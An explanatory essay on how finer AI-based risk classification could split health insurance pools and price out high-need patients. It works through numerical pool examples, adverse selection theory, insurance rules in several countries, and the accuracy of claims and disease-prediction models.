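# How AI risk classification could split insurance pools and price out high-need patients

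## What does an insurance pool share, and how are people sorted within it?

Risk classification means sorting people by how much an insurer expects their claims to cost. Insurers use it to set prices and decide whom to accept. In health insurance, it determines how the cost of illness is divided between people who are ill, or likely to become ill, and everyone else. Insurers have long sorted people by age, occupation and answers to a medical questionnaire. A newer method uses machine-learning models, which find patterns in large files of past claims, prescriptions and other records. If these models sort people more finely, low-risk people may find cheaper cover elsewhere, and people whose conditions make high costs predictable may be left in a pool they cannot afford.

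### One pool, two prices

*Risk Pooling* (2017), a guide from the American Academy of Actuaries, describes a risk pool as a group of people whose medical costs a health insurer combines to calculate premiums.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 people, each member needs either a $100,000 treatment or nothing in a given year. For 900 of them, the chance of needing the treatment is 2%. The other 100 have a condition that raises the chance to 20%. A person's expected cost is the average claim an insurer would predict for them. Here it is the chance of needing the treatment multiplied by the bill, which comes to $2,000 for each member of the larger group and $20,000 for each member of the smaller one. The insurer should expect about 18 claims from the 900 and 20 from the 100, or 38 claims totaling $3.8 million. If everyone pays the same, the premium is $3,800, before adding administration, taxes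 and profit. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, describes a short-term contract in these terms, with each member paying a known sum at the start of the year and the insurer taking on a loss that nobody yet knows.

The average cost per member is more predictable in a larger pool. It would typically differ from the expected $3,800 by about $580 in a pool of 1,000 members, but by only about $58 in a pool of 100,000 with the same mix of members. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that premiums depend on the average cost of the people in the pool, so adding members does not lower premiums if the average stays the same.

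If the insurer asks applicants about the condition, it can charge the two groups different prices. Underwriting is the insurer's assessment of an applicant, and it can end in acceptance at the standard price, acceptance at a higher price, acceptance with some condition excluded, or refusal. Applicants whom the insurer treats as alike and charges the same price form a risk class. With two classes instead of one, the 900 low-risk members pay $2,000 each and the 100 high-risk members pay $20,000 each. Under the single price, each low-risk member paid $1,800 more than their own expected cost and each high-risk member paid $16,200 less, so $1.62 million a year passed from the low-risk group to the high-risk group. This predictable transfer is called a cross-subsidy, and charging each class its own price eliminates it.

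### Luck and predictable difference

After the split, people within each class still share the risk of a large bill, because nobody can predict which of them will have one. In the class of 900, about 18 people will face a $100,000 bill, and the premiums of the other 882 will help to pay it. In the class of 100, about 80 people will pay $20,000 in premiums and claim nothing.

Writers on insurance distinguish two things a pool can share. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on how to choose fairness measures for AI systems, uses "chance solidarity" for sharing luck among people with similar risks and "risk solidarity" for sharing the risks themselves equally. "Solidarity" alone usually means the principle behind the cross-subsidy, that people with low risks should help pay for people with high ones.

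De Wit and Van Eeghen, in *Rate Making and Society's Sense of Fairness* (1984), gave the distinction an exact form. They worked in the research department of a Dutch insurer, and they wanted to clear up a confusion between actuaries and everyone else. Write X for the claims of a member picked at random, and Θ for that member's true level of risk. The variance of X, a standard measure of how widely outcomes scatter, then splits into two parts:

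Var(X) = E[Var(X | Θ)] + Var(E[X | Θ])

The first term on the right is the variation due to luck, which remains among people with the same Θ, averaged over the pool. The other term is the predictable variation between people's expected costs. An insurer that charges everyone the average bears both, but one that knows Θ and prices on it bears only the variation due to luck, and its members bear the predictable part through unequal premiums.

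In the pool of 1,000, luck accounts for 92% of the variance in members' bills, and predictable differences between members account for 8%. By this measure, classification removes very little of the risk that members shared, but it raises the high-risk group's price more than fivefold. This is because a few enormous bills dominate the variance, while premiums follow average bills. Variance is therefore useful for judging how much uncertainty an insurer carries, but it doesn't reliably show who ends up paying.

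De Wit and Van Eeghen were answering a complaint that people still make, that finer pricing ends with everybody paying their own claims. Their formula shows that it need not, because even an insurer with perfect knowledge of Θ would still have the luck term to pool. Reilly (2025), in *What impact will AI have on risk pooling?*, written for the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, is more pessimistic and calls the industry's dream of "an insurance of one" the antithesis of risk pooling. Which view is right depends on the person. For somebody with a 2% or a 20% chance of a claim, there is plenty of luck left to share. But for somebody with a rare inherited disease whose medicine costs $100,000 every year, the chance of that claim is close to 100%. There is almost no luck to share, and a premium that matched the expected cost would roughly equal the bill, so insurance can help with that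 cost only through the cross-subsidy.

Insurers observe only clues to Θ, so De Wit and Van Eeghen divide the predictable difference again, into a part that insurers can detect from those clues and a part they cannot. Suppose the questionnaire identifies only half of the 100 high-risk people. Those 50 pay $20,000. The remaining 50 stay in the class with the other 900 people, where everyone now pays about $2,947, so they still receive an unintended cross-subsidy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) holds that private insurance usually shares only luck. That seems right as a description of what insurers aim for, but in practice they have always shared more because they could not tell their customers apart. De Wit and Van Eeghen make this point about the years before computers, when risk factors were hard to find and the cross-subsidy was "unavoidably" considerable.

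The two kinds of sharing also depend on different conditions. People who dislike risk enough will pay to share luck out of self-interest. The cross-subsidy lasts only if insurers cannot tell who is at higher risk, they are not allowed to act on that difference, or the people paying extra cannot find cheaper coverage.

### Selection, and the rules against it

At a single price of $3,800, cover is a bargain for the 100 and a poor deal for many of the 900. When the price does not reflect people's risk, those at higher risk tend to buy or keep cover and those at lower risk tend to leave, which is called adverse selection. This raises the average cost of those who remain, and therefore the premium, which may drive out more healthy people.

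Insurers can sort people too. Under the single price, each low-risk member brings an expected gain of $1,800 and each high-risk member an expected loss of $16,200, so insurers have a reason to attract low-risk members and avoid high-risk ones, a practice called cream-skimming. It can continue even if pricing by risk is banned. De Wit and Van Eeghen describe insurers refusing or "forgetting" applications from unwanted groups, and planning their marketing so that the people they want apply.

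Two rules protect people with high expected costs. Community rating forbids insurers to vary premiums with a person's health. Its pure form also forbids varying them by age or sex, while the more common "modified" form allows a few such factors. Guaranteed issue requires insurers to accept every applicant. Each rule is weak without the other. If insurers could not charge the 100 high-cost people more than $3,800 but could reject them, they would have every reason to do so. Guaranteed issue alone would still let insurers charge them $20,000.

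Experience rating sets the premium for a group, usually an employer's staff, from that group's own past or predicted claims. Insurers normally use it for large employers. In Washington State, most employers with 51 or more workers negotiate their rates with the insurer, according to *The difference between rates and premiums* from the state's Office of the Insurance Commissioner. One sick person barely changes the average cost in a large workforce, but in a firm of ten, one worker from the high-risk group raises the expected cost per person from $2,000 to $3,800, and a second raises it to $5,600.

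### Where health affects access or price

Wilkie's *Mutuality and solidarity* distinguishes private insurance, where people pay according to the best estimate of the risk they bring, from state social insurance, where they share losses and pay on some other basis. State social insurance has to be comprehensive and compulsory. Compulsion counters adverse selection because healthy people cannot leave. In the UK, people must contribute to the National Health Service through taxes. The Netherlands and Switzerland use private insurers, but residents must buy basic cover and insurers must accept them regardless of health.

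| Market | What insurers may price | Whom they must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded care (UK) | No premium | All eligible residents |
| Compulsory basic cover (Netherlands, Switzerland) | Not health | Every resident |
| US individual cover under the Affordable Care Act | Age, location, tobacco use, family members, type of plan | Every applicant, in enrolment periods |
| US small employers, community-rated | Mainly age, location and tobacco use | Every small employer |
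| US small employers, level-funded | The group's health and claims | No general federal duty to accept |
| US Medicare supplement (Medigap) | Not pre-existing conditions in the first six months; health afterwards | Everyone aged 65 or over in those six months; later, only in special cases or some states |
| German private health cover | Age and health at entry | Nobody, except in the basic tariff |
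| Life, disability and critical illness cover | Age, health and other risk factors | Usually nobody |

The strictest American rules apply to people who buy their own insurance. *How insurance companies set health premiums*, on the federal site HealthCare.gov, lists the only factors that may affect the price. Insurers may charge older people up to three times as much as younger ones, and tobacco users up to 50% more. They may not consider current health, medical history or sex, and every plan must cover existing conditions from its first day. Insurers must also accept all applicants, a rule known as guaranteed issue, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Ensuring Access, Affordability, Choice, and Competition in the Individual Health Insurance Market* (2025). The same brief warns that cover outside these rules, such as short-term plans, could draw healthier people away.

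Community rating applies to small employers that buy an ordinary insured plan, but not to those that pay their workers' claims themselves. Their cost depends on what the participants spend on care, as Word & Brown's *CBO Prepares Congress For New Small Employer Health Fight* (2026) explains. Many of these employers use a level-funded plan, in which they make fixed monthly payments and buy stop-loss insurance to cover claims above a set amount. Association health plans, which let employers or self-employed people buy coverage together, can also avoid community rating. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, notes that these plans can base prices on proxies for health, such as occupation.

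Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, leaves patients to pay part of their bills and, in its traditional form, sets no limit on that part. Medigap policies fill the gap, and 12.9 million people had one in 2024. Medicare's guide, *Get ready to buy*, describes a single six-month window that opens when a person is 65 or older and has Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services. During the window, insurers cannot refuse an applicant or charge more for existing illness, but afterwards they generally can do both. *Medigap Guaranteed Issue Requirements* (Freed, Issaka and colleagues, 2026), a review for the health policy organisation KFF, explains that the window is limited because people who could join at any time might wait until they were ill. It also reports that, once the window closes, an insurer may turn down an applicant because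 a doctor has recommended a test that the applicant has not yet had.

A few states are more generous than federal law. Connecticut, Massachusetts, Maine and New York give everyone aged 65 or over a yearly or permanent right to buy a Medigap policy. A 2025 Delaware law provides guaranteed issue without community rating. People in Medicare Advantage, Medicare's private alternative, get two periods a year when Medigap insurers cannot refuse them but may still charge them more on medical grounds. Disabled people under 65 have no federal right to a Medigap policy, though 38 states require insurers to offer them at least one.

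Germany runs both systems. Most people must join the statutory scheme, including, in 2025, employees earning less than €73,800 a year, according to *Alternativen in jeder Lebenslage* (2025), a brochure from the PKV-Verband, the private insurers' association. People exempt from this requirement can insure privately, at a premium that depends on their age and health at entry. BaFin, the financial regulator, calls this the principle of equivalence. Applicants must answer truthfully about their health, and the insurer may add a surcharge based on what it learns. Because the assessment happens at entry, a member who later falls ill and stays with the same insurer has some protection against reclassification risk, the risk that a person's premium rises because their health has worsened. Switching is harder because a new insurer need not accept them, except in the basic tariff, according to BaFin's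 *Private health and compulsory long-term care insurance* (2025). The legal publisher Haufe explains that insurers cannot add a surcharge for existing illness in this tariff, and that the premium cannot exceed the statutory scheme's maximum contribution.

Life insurance usually runs for many years, so the insurer's initial check has a lasting effect. Disability cover pays an income to people who can no longer work, and critical illness cover pays a lump sum on diagnosis of a listed disease. For all three, insurers commonly ask about health and may charge more or refuse cover. Reilly says that UK life insurers have spent a generation adding risk factors to lower their headline prices, and that more applicants now pay extra or get no cover as a result. Wilkie notes that under the UK's Disability Discrimination Act, insurers had to use relevant information to justify offering disabled people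 worse terms. The Equality Act 2010 replaced it in Great Britain and keeps a similar test, which insurers can pass with good evidence of higher risk.

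## How does a more accurate risk estimate shrink a pool?

The pool described earlier had 900 low-risk members with an average expected cost of $2,000. Suppose finer data show that 600 of them have an expected cost of $1,000 and 300 have one of $4,000. The other 100 members of the pool still have an expected cost of $20,000. Total expected claims are still $3.8 million, so a single premium is still $3,800, leaving out insurers' expenses.

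This pool can shrink in two ways. If a rival insurer can tell which members are healthier, it may offer them a lower price. If insurers can't tell but the members know their own risk, the healthier ones may decide that cover is not worth $3,800. The premium for those who stay can rise by the same steps in both cases, but the people who leave get cheaper cover in the first case and go without cover in the second. A pool that survives when only its members know their risk may still fail when a rival insurer can estimate that risk well.

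### A rival that can tell people apart

Suppose the rival charges each group its own expected cost. The 600 can pay $1,000 instead of $3,800, so they leave. The 300 stay at first, because the rival would charge them $4,000 and the pool charges $200 less. But the 400 people still in the pool have expected claims of $3.2 million, and at $3,800 each they pay in only $1.52 million. The original insurer has to charge $8,000 each to break even. The 300 then move to the rival for half that premium, which leaves the last 100 in the pool with a premium of $20,000.

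Nobody's health has changed, and total expected claims are still $3.8 million, but the bill is divided differently. The 600 together save $1.68 million a year. The 100 together pay $1.62 million more than they did at the start, and the 300 pay $60,000 more, or $200 each.

In *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, Barry and Charpentier (2022) explain why, when one insurer splits its prices by risk, others tend to follow. The first insurer attracts the lowest-risk customers, and its competitors lose money until they split their prices too.

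The 600 may not get the whole saving. If only one insurer can recognise them, it can charge $3,700 and make $2,700 profit on each. The price falls towards $1,000 only when several insurers can recognise them and compete. *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss* (Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi, 2025) models competition between insurers that all know more than their customers, but some more than others, and finds that their knowledge may or may not be revealed in the market. The 100 face $20,000 in both cases, because their premium depends on who has left the pool, not on what those people now pay elsewhere.

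The rival can undercut the pool even with an imperfect model. Suppose that ten of the 600 people it accepts as healthy belong to the high-cost group. Its average cost is then $1,317 instead of $1,000, still almost $2,500 below the pool's premium. Missing healthy people has a larger effect. If the model recognises only half of the 600, the other 300 stay in the pool, and the pool's premium rises to $5,000 instead of $8,000. If the rival can also recognise the middle group, they leave too, and the premium settles at $5,750. The 300 healthy people the model missed then pay $5,750 for cover that costs $1,000 to provide, which lowers the premium for the 100 high-cost people. Each gain in accuracy removes more of this cross-subsidy.

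Italian car insurers differ substantially in how precisely they rate risk, according to *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026). An earlier summary of the research by Xin, in *Competing on Information in Selection Markets*, describes contracts and claims from 2013 to 2021 and adds that the companies with less accurate ratings tended to be more cost-efficient. Lower expenses can offset some of what a poorly informed insurer loses on selection. In the example, though, the less accurate insurer would need a cost advantage of $2,800 per member to keep the 600.

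Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, applies the argument to AI models that insurers can buy ready-trained. In one example, an image model identifies worn roofs that existing price categories had missed, and a competitor uses it to offer lower premiums to owners of sound roofs. If they switch, the original insurer keeps the worse roofs and has to raise its price, perhaps more than once. Because insurers no longer need to build such a model themselves, more of them could make the distinction. Blier-Wong says the outcome depends on whether the insurer may use the information, what contracts competitors offer, and whether policyholders are willing to switch. As with the 100, a household whose hazard has not changed may lose a subsidy it did not know it had and find cover unaffordable.

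### Customers who know more than insurers

Now suppose no insurer can tell the members apart, but each member knows their own expected cost and will pay up to $1,500 above it to avoid risk. The 600 will pay up to $2,500, which is less than the $3,800 premium, so they drop out and the premium rises to $8,000. The 300 will pay up to $5,500, so they drop out too, and the premium rises to $20,000. The 100 will pay up to $21,500, so they stay. The premium rises in the same steps as before, but now the 900 who left have no insurance, even though they were all willing to pay what it costs to cover them.

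If people will pay up to $3,000 above their expected cost, the 600 will accept any premium up to $4,000. They stay at $3,800, so nobody else has a reason to leave. If people will pay less than $2,800 above their expected cost, the 600 leave and the premium rises to $8,000. The 300 then leave too, because staying would mean paying $4,000 above their expected cost, and only the 100 remain. Even if the 600 are willing to pay $4,000, a rival insurer that can tell people apart can draw them away by offering the same cover for $1,000.

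| Who knows each person's risk | The 600 pay | The 300 pay | The 100 pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3,800 | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| A rival insurer | $1,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Only customers, who will pay $1,500 extra | Uninsured | Uninsured | $20,000 |
| Only customers, who will pay $3,000 extra | $3,800 | $3,800 | $3,800 |

The classic economic models of adverse selection concern customers' private knowledge. Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, that such knowledge can destroy a market. Suppose that cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer would value it at one and a half times as much. Every car should change hands. But buyers cannot see quality, so at any price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value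 at three-quarters of p, so they refuse to buy. This happens at every price, so nobody trades.

Akerlof then asked why the price of medical insurance did not simply rise to match the risk for Americans over 65, who had great difficulty buying it before Medicare. His answer was that applicants could judge their own health better than insurers could, so each price rise left a sicker group of buyers, and there might be no price at which insurers could sell. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. These figures fit his theory, but they also fit other explanations. Akerlof briefly notes that insurers were doing their own "adverse selection", which his car model leaves out. Group insurance favored the healthy because people generally had to be healthy to have a job, so cover was least available to those who most needed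 it.

In the example, the market survives because the last 100 people are still uncertain enough about their medical bills that insurance is worth more to them than it costs. People who knew their exact bills in advance would also leave once an insurer added its expenses to the premium.

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) model a market where insurers choose both the price and the amount of cover. Customers differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know but insurers don't, and each customer buys one policy. A set of contracts is stable if none of them loses money and any new contract an insurer could add would lose money. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that a single shared contract is never stable in this market. Low-risk people value a dollar of cover less because they are less likely to collect it. A rival can therefore offer slightly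 less cover at a price that attracts low-risk people but not high-risk people. Only the low-risk people switch, and the shared contract starts to lose money. The rival needs no data about individual customers, because they sort themselves by the contract they choose.

The only outcome that can be stable has two contracts, each priced to match the risk of the people who buy it. High-risk people get full cover, while low-risk people get only partial cover, too little to attract high-risk people. For example, suppose each person has $100,000, and an accident would take all of it. The chance of an accident is 20% for low-risk people and 60% for high-risk people, and satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common way to represent dislike of risk. High-risk people pay $60,000 for full cover. Low-risk people would like full cover for $20,000, but high-risk people would buy it at that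 price too. To prevent this, insurers can sell low-risk people only about $20,000 of cover, for about $4,000. Low-risk people then bear four-fifths of any loss, and high-risk people are no better off as a result.

Sometimes even the pair of contracts is unstable. If there are few high-risk people, sharing a contract with them costs low-risk people little, so low-risk people prefer that to such limited cover. But the shared contract can't last either, so the market has no stable outcome.

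These results change the conclusion about the pool whose members will pay $3,000 extra. That pool holds together as long as everybody buys the same policy. If insurers may sell a policy with less coverage, a rival could attract the 600 without knowing who they are. But these results depend on the theory's assumptions. The economist Charles Wilson assumed that insurers drop policies that a newcomer has made unprofitable, and found that a shared contract could then survive. The original model also assumes that insurers know a customer has no other policy. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later dropped that assumption and found that a stable outcome always exists, in which everyone buys a shared contract and high-risk people add a second policy that they do not disclose.

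In a footnote, Rothschild and Stiglitz also considered insurers that know each customer's chance of an accident. The market then splits into submarkets, one for each level of risk, and everyone buys full cover at their own price. For an economist studying missing information, this case posed no problem because everyone willing to pay the cost of their cover gets it, but the premium for the 100 is $20,000.

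### What better information changes

Insurers often defend finer classification as a cure for adverse selection. In the example, that defence is sound if the pool has already collapsed, but not if it is holding. Suppose it has collapsed because members would pay only $1,500 extra, leaving the 900 uninsured and the 100 paying $20,000. If insurers now learn each person's risk, they can offer the 600 cover for $1,000 and the 300 cover for $4,000. Each of the 900 gets cover they value at $1,500 more than its price, a total gain of $1.35 million a year, and the 100 are no worse off. If members would instead pay $3,000 extra, the pool holds and the same information brings nobody into insurance. It lowers the premium of the 600 and adds $16,200 to the premium of each of the 100.

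The benefit of better prediction therefore depends on how badly adverse selection was damaging the market beforehand. In either case, the 100 high-need people face a price of $20,000 once insurers know everyone's risk. The example assumes they can pay it. Anyone who can't will go without cover, even though insurers and customers now agree about the risk and the classical problem of hidden knowledge has disappeared. Insurers may also refuse to cover high-need people at all.

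This may help to explain why, as Marginal Revolution's *Adverse selection is NOT the problem* (2005) observes, health policies sold to individual Americans were not relatively expensive, even though they should have been if mainly sick people were buying them. Insurers could at that time assess applicants' health and turn some of them down, so one would expect moderate prices for the people they accepted. Those prices are little guide to the situation of the people they rejected.

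Eling, Gemmo and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 papers in *Big data, risk classification, and privacy in insurance markets*. They report an argument by Brunnermeier and colleagues that data analysis can reverse the old imbalance, so that insurers know more than their customers. They add that finer prices might not follow, because an insurer that needs customers' private data may have to offer a discount for it, and the discount can cost more than the extra precision earns. In their model, a more accurate method does not necessarily give an insurer an incentive to create more risk classes. The insurer has less reason to hold back if it already has the data or can buy it without asking the customer for anything.

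### What can hold a pool together

Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, calls adverse selection "an exaggerated threat", chiefly because customers may not know enough to select against insurers. The theory assumes that people know their own chance of a loss, but in practice they have to estimate it, and they do it badly. In one survey that Siegelman cites, 46% of American drivers placed themselves among the safest 20%. Even trained experts rarely do better than simple statistical formulas. In a review of 136 studies comparing the two, the formulas did clearly better in 47%, about equally well in another 47%, and worse in only 6%, although the experts usually had more information. An ordinary customer is therefore probably no better than an actuary at estimating the customer's risk.

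People also react slowly. Siegelman cites research on term life insurance, which pays out if the buyer dies within a set period. In that market, a 10% price rise reduced purchases by only about 4% or 5%, and higher-risk people did not rush to buy more. A little inertia can hold together a pool that would collapse if everyone acted on every small difference.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because cautious people may both buy more insurance and take better care of themselves. This pattern is called propitious selection. In Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry's study of long-term care insurance, which Siegelman considers the best evidence for it, people who expected to need a nursing home tended to buy more cover. People who spent more on preventive health care also tended to buy more, but they were less likely to enter a nursing home. The two tendencies cancelled out,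 so buyers as a group were no costlier than other people.

Siegelman also gives a numerical example of a pool that holds together. It uses the same 20% and 60% chances of losing everything, with equal numbers in each group, but makes the low-risk people much more averse to risk. On the scale used above, they would slightly rather pay $40,000 for full cover in the shared pool than $20,000 for a policy that left them the first $65,610 of any loss. Siegelman concludes that such a pool has no tendency to unravel. That goes too far, because the example compares the pool with only one alternative, and people who are reluctant to give up insurance may still switch to another pool. A rival could charge $37,000 and leave customers the first $10,000 of a loss. With the preferences Siegelman assumes, only the low-risk people would switch, and the rival would expect to pay out only $18,000 per customer.

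Much of Siegelman's case has the same difficulty. If statistical methods predict risk better than personal judgment does, insurers face less of a threat from customers and more from a rival with a better formula. Siegelman writes that selection by insurers deserves as much attention as selection by customers, but most of the essay's evidence concerns customers.

Inertia does help a pool against a rival. If half of the 600 never look for a better price, the pool keeps 300 of them, just as it does when the rival's model fails to recognise them. But each of the 600 would save $2,800 every year by switching, and would face the trouble of switching only once. Someone who would pay $5,000 to avoid that trouble is better off staying if they count one year of savings, but leaving if they count two. Relying on inertia also makes healthy members pay more for not shopping around, and a broker or comparison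 website can quickly weaken that inertia.

Size also gives a pool some protection, because the safety margin an insurer needs in case claims exceed the average is smaller per person in a large pool. *Better Together* (Donahue and Barocas, 2021) proves that low-risk and high-risk people can both pay less in one evenly priced pool than in two separate ones. The paper leaves out health insurance, which many societies treat as a right, and the saving is small compared with the differences in people's expected health costs. With 100,000 people in the proportions of the example, bills of $100,000 and a margin of two standard deviations, pooling all three groups saves about $81 a person, while the 600 can each save $2,800 by leaving.

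Siegelman found that economists had debunked several famous spirals. Critics predicted collapse when New York introduced community rating, but a careful study found no sign that one had begun. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans gave up community rating for employers in the late 1950s, supposedly because rivals had taken the healthy groups, but their group members had been no costlier than their rivals' members. Among people who bought their own policies, however, Blue Cross members did have higher medical costs. This is what one would expect when competitors know more about applicants' health, since Blue Cross accepted individuals on a simple health statement while its commercial rivals screened them rigorously.

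Siegelman wrote about insurance in general, and the evidence on health insurance may be less reassuring than the evidence on other kinds. Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, concluded that the link between risk and the amount of cover people buy varies across markets. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, The Incidental Economist's summary of their review, says a large body of research supports the existence of adverse selection in health insurance.

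The best-documented spiral in Siegelman's essay happened at Harvard University. Staff could choose between an expensive plan that let them pick their own doctors and several cheaper managed-care plans. Harvard had been paying the same percentage of every plan's premium. When it switched to paying the same dollar amount for each plan, the expensive plan cost its members much more, and younger and healthier staff moved to the cheaper ones. Enrolment in the expensive plan fell by about 75% in three years, premiums for those who stayed rose nearly fivefold, and Harvard withdrew the plan.

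Siegelman warns against reading too much into this case, because almost everyone at Harvard kept some kind of insurance, and giving up cover is a much bigger step than changing plans. This is a good reason to doubt that healthy people will abandon insurance in large numbers. But it also suggests that a pool is in most danger when its healthy members can switch to cheaper cover. A rival with a better risk estimate gives them that option, as level-funded plans may do for small American employers with healthy staff.

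## How well can AI predict a person's claims, and where do insurers use it?

The rival insurer in the earlier examples knew which group each person belonged to. A real insurer has to estimate this with a claims model, a formula that calculates a person's expected cost from what the insurer knows about them. To build one, the insurer uses people's records from one year to predict their costs in the next, and adjusts the formula to reduce the errors. It then tests the model on people whose records it had set aside. How many members a rival can draw away from a pool depends partly on how accurate the model is.

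### From a few rating factors to whole medical records

Insurers usually start with regression. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version, in which the insurer predicts how many claims a person will make and how much an average claim will cost, then multiplies the two. Each rating factor raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed percentage. For example, if the base cost is $3,000 and the formula multiplies it by 1.8 for people over 60 and by 1.3 for smokers, a smoker over 60 has an expected cost of $7,020. Such a formula is easy to check, but when factors matter more in combination than separately, it misses the extra effect unless an actuary thinks to add the combination.

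Decision trees find predictive combinations of traits automatically. The software splits people into two groups using the yes-or-no question that most reduces the prediction error, such as whether they are over 60. It then splits each group again in the same way. Everyone in the same final group gets the same prediction. A single tree is easy to read but not very accurate, and a small change in the data can produce a very different tree. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and combines their predictions. On Belgian insurance data, Henckaerts and colleagues found that boosted trees outperformed regression.

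Medical records are harder to use because they contain thousands of codes. Medicare uses a formula to predict costs so that it can pay private plans more for sicker members. Experts sorted selected diagnoses into 115 categories for this formula, and each category adds a fixed amount to the prediction. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) used software to sort the codes instead in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*. They turned each diagnosis code into a list of 50 numbers, called an embedding, so that related codes have similar numbers. They then grouped the codes into 250 clusters, scored each patient by how close their diagnoses were to each cluster, and trained boosted trees to predict costs from these scores, age and sex. Almost half the people in their data had no diagnosis in any of Medicare's categories, so Medicare's formula could predict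 their costs only from age and sex. The new model, called Franklin, could also use common minor conditions such as urinary tract infections.

Some newer models also use the order and timing of events. *Neural Marked Point Processes for Health Insurance Claims* (Flonner, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to process each person's visits, prescriptions and hospital stays as a sequence. The model can then predict different future costs after an outpatient visit depending on whether a hospital stay came before it.

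Pretrained models save insurers some of this work. A developer trains them on very large collections of text, images or other data. The models can then turn a medical description or a claims handler's note into a list of numbers that a pricing formula can use, and the insurer uses its own claims to link those numbers to costs. However, Blier-Wong cites a 2026 comparison on French and Belgian car insurance in which a model pretrained on tables of data did not consistently beat regression or boosted trees. Pretrained models are probably more useful for notes and images that insurers already hold but have never managed to put into a table.

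### How much of the cost a model predicts

A common measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in costs that a model predicts:

R² = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (variance of costs)

R² is 0 for a model that predicts the average cost for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. In De Wit and Van Eeghen's terms, it is the share of the variance that comes from differences an insurer can detect.

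R² also shows how far apart premiums will be if each person pays their predicted cost. Suppose a model is well calibrated, so that people with a prediction of $5,000 really do cost $5,000 on average. The variance of costs then splits into the variance of the predictions and the average squared error. The variance of the predictions is therefore R² times the variance of costs, and taking square roots gives:

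standard deviation of premiums = √R² × standard deviation of costs

The table applies this to a population whose individual costs have an illustrative standard deviation of $15,000. The R² values of 0.15 and 0.25 are also illustrative. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the other two R² values by using Medicare members' 2018 diagnoses to predict their 2019 costs.

| R² | Source of the R² | Standard deviation of premiums |
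|---|---|---|
| 0.110 | Medicare's official formula | $4,970 |
| 0.121 | Franklin | $5,220 |
| 0.15 | Illustration | $5,810 |
| 0.25 | Illustration | $7,500 |

Even a weak model can spread premiums widely, because their standard deviation scales with the square root of the model's R². A model with an R² of 0.15 leaves 85% of the variance in costs unexplained, but the standard deviation of its premiums is 39% of the standard deviation of costs.

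Machine learning improved Medicare's predictions very little, as measured by R². On the table's scale, Franklin widens the spread of premiums by only about $240. But R² depends heavily on a few enormous bills. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated it on the logarithm of cost, which treats the gap between $200 and $2,000 as equal to the one between $20,000 and $200,000. On that measure, Franklin scored 0.44 and the official formula 0.15.

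The difference came mostly from people with low costs. Franklin correctly identified 60% of the cheapest fifth of members, who each cost less than $414 in the year, while the official formula identified about 35%. For the most expensive fifth, the figures were 47% and 44%. A competitor trying to attract healthy customers would benefit most from being better at identifying low-cost members.

A small increase in R² can come with large price changes. In the pool of 1,000, separating the 900 low-risk members from the 100 high-risk ones gives an R² of 0.080. Splitting the 900 again, into 600 who cost $1,000 each and 300 who cost $4,000 each, raises R² only to 0.085, but it halves the price for the 600, from $2,000 to $1,000, and doubles it for the 300, to $4,000.

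Insurers could probably do better than Franklin's score. To make the comparison fair, Shenfeld and colleagues gave Franklin only the information the official formula uses, which leaves out past spending, prescriptions and test results. They excluded people who died, people with kidney failure and low-income people who also had Medicaid, so the result may not hold for some of the most expensive patients.

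Flonner used survey data on about 5,100 Americans to rank people by predicted cost for 2022, then checked how much of the actual spending came from the tenth predicted to cost the most. When a regression used personal characteristics such as age, that tenth accounted for 17.6% of spending. Adding a summary of the previous year's care raised the share to 34.2%, and the transformer, which used the full sequence of events, reached 40.3%. So the simple summary of past care improved the ranking more than the switch to a neural network did. The comparison is good evidence only about ranking, because both regressions greatly overestimated spending in dollars.

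### Forecasting disease

Other models predict illnesses instead of bills. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who develops the disease than to a random person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, built a model called Delphi-2M that treats a life as a sequence of diagnoses, as a chatbot treats text as a sequence of words. They trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research project. It uses a person's diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking to estimate the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and the time until the next one appears. It can also simulate the rest of the person's medical history, one diagnosis at a time.

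Delphi-2M's average AUC was 0.76, falling to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. When the researchers applied it unchanged to 1.9 million people in Denmark, its average AUC was 0.67. They also had the model simulate people's future health from what was known about them at 60. Of the diagnoses it simulated for the first year, 17% were correct, compared with 12–13% using age and sex alone. A single blood test predicted diabetes better than the model did.

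The model's AUC for death was 0.97, but a life insurer would learn little new from many of these predictions because they follow a grave diagnosis. In one example, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold, but the insurer's questionnaire would already have revealed that diagnosis. Insurers would learn more from long-range forecasts for people who seem healthy, but those forecasts are less accurate. Genetic data could improve them, though patients may know their genetic risks before insurers do.

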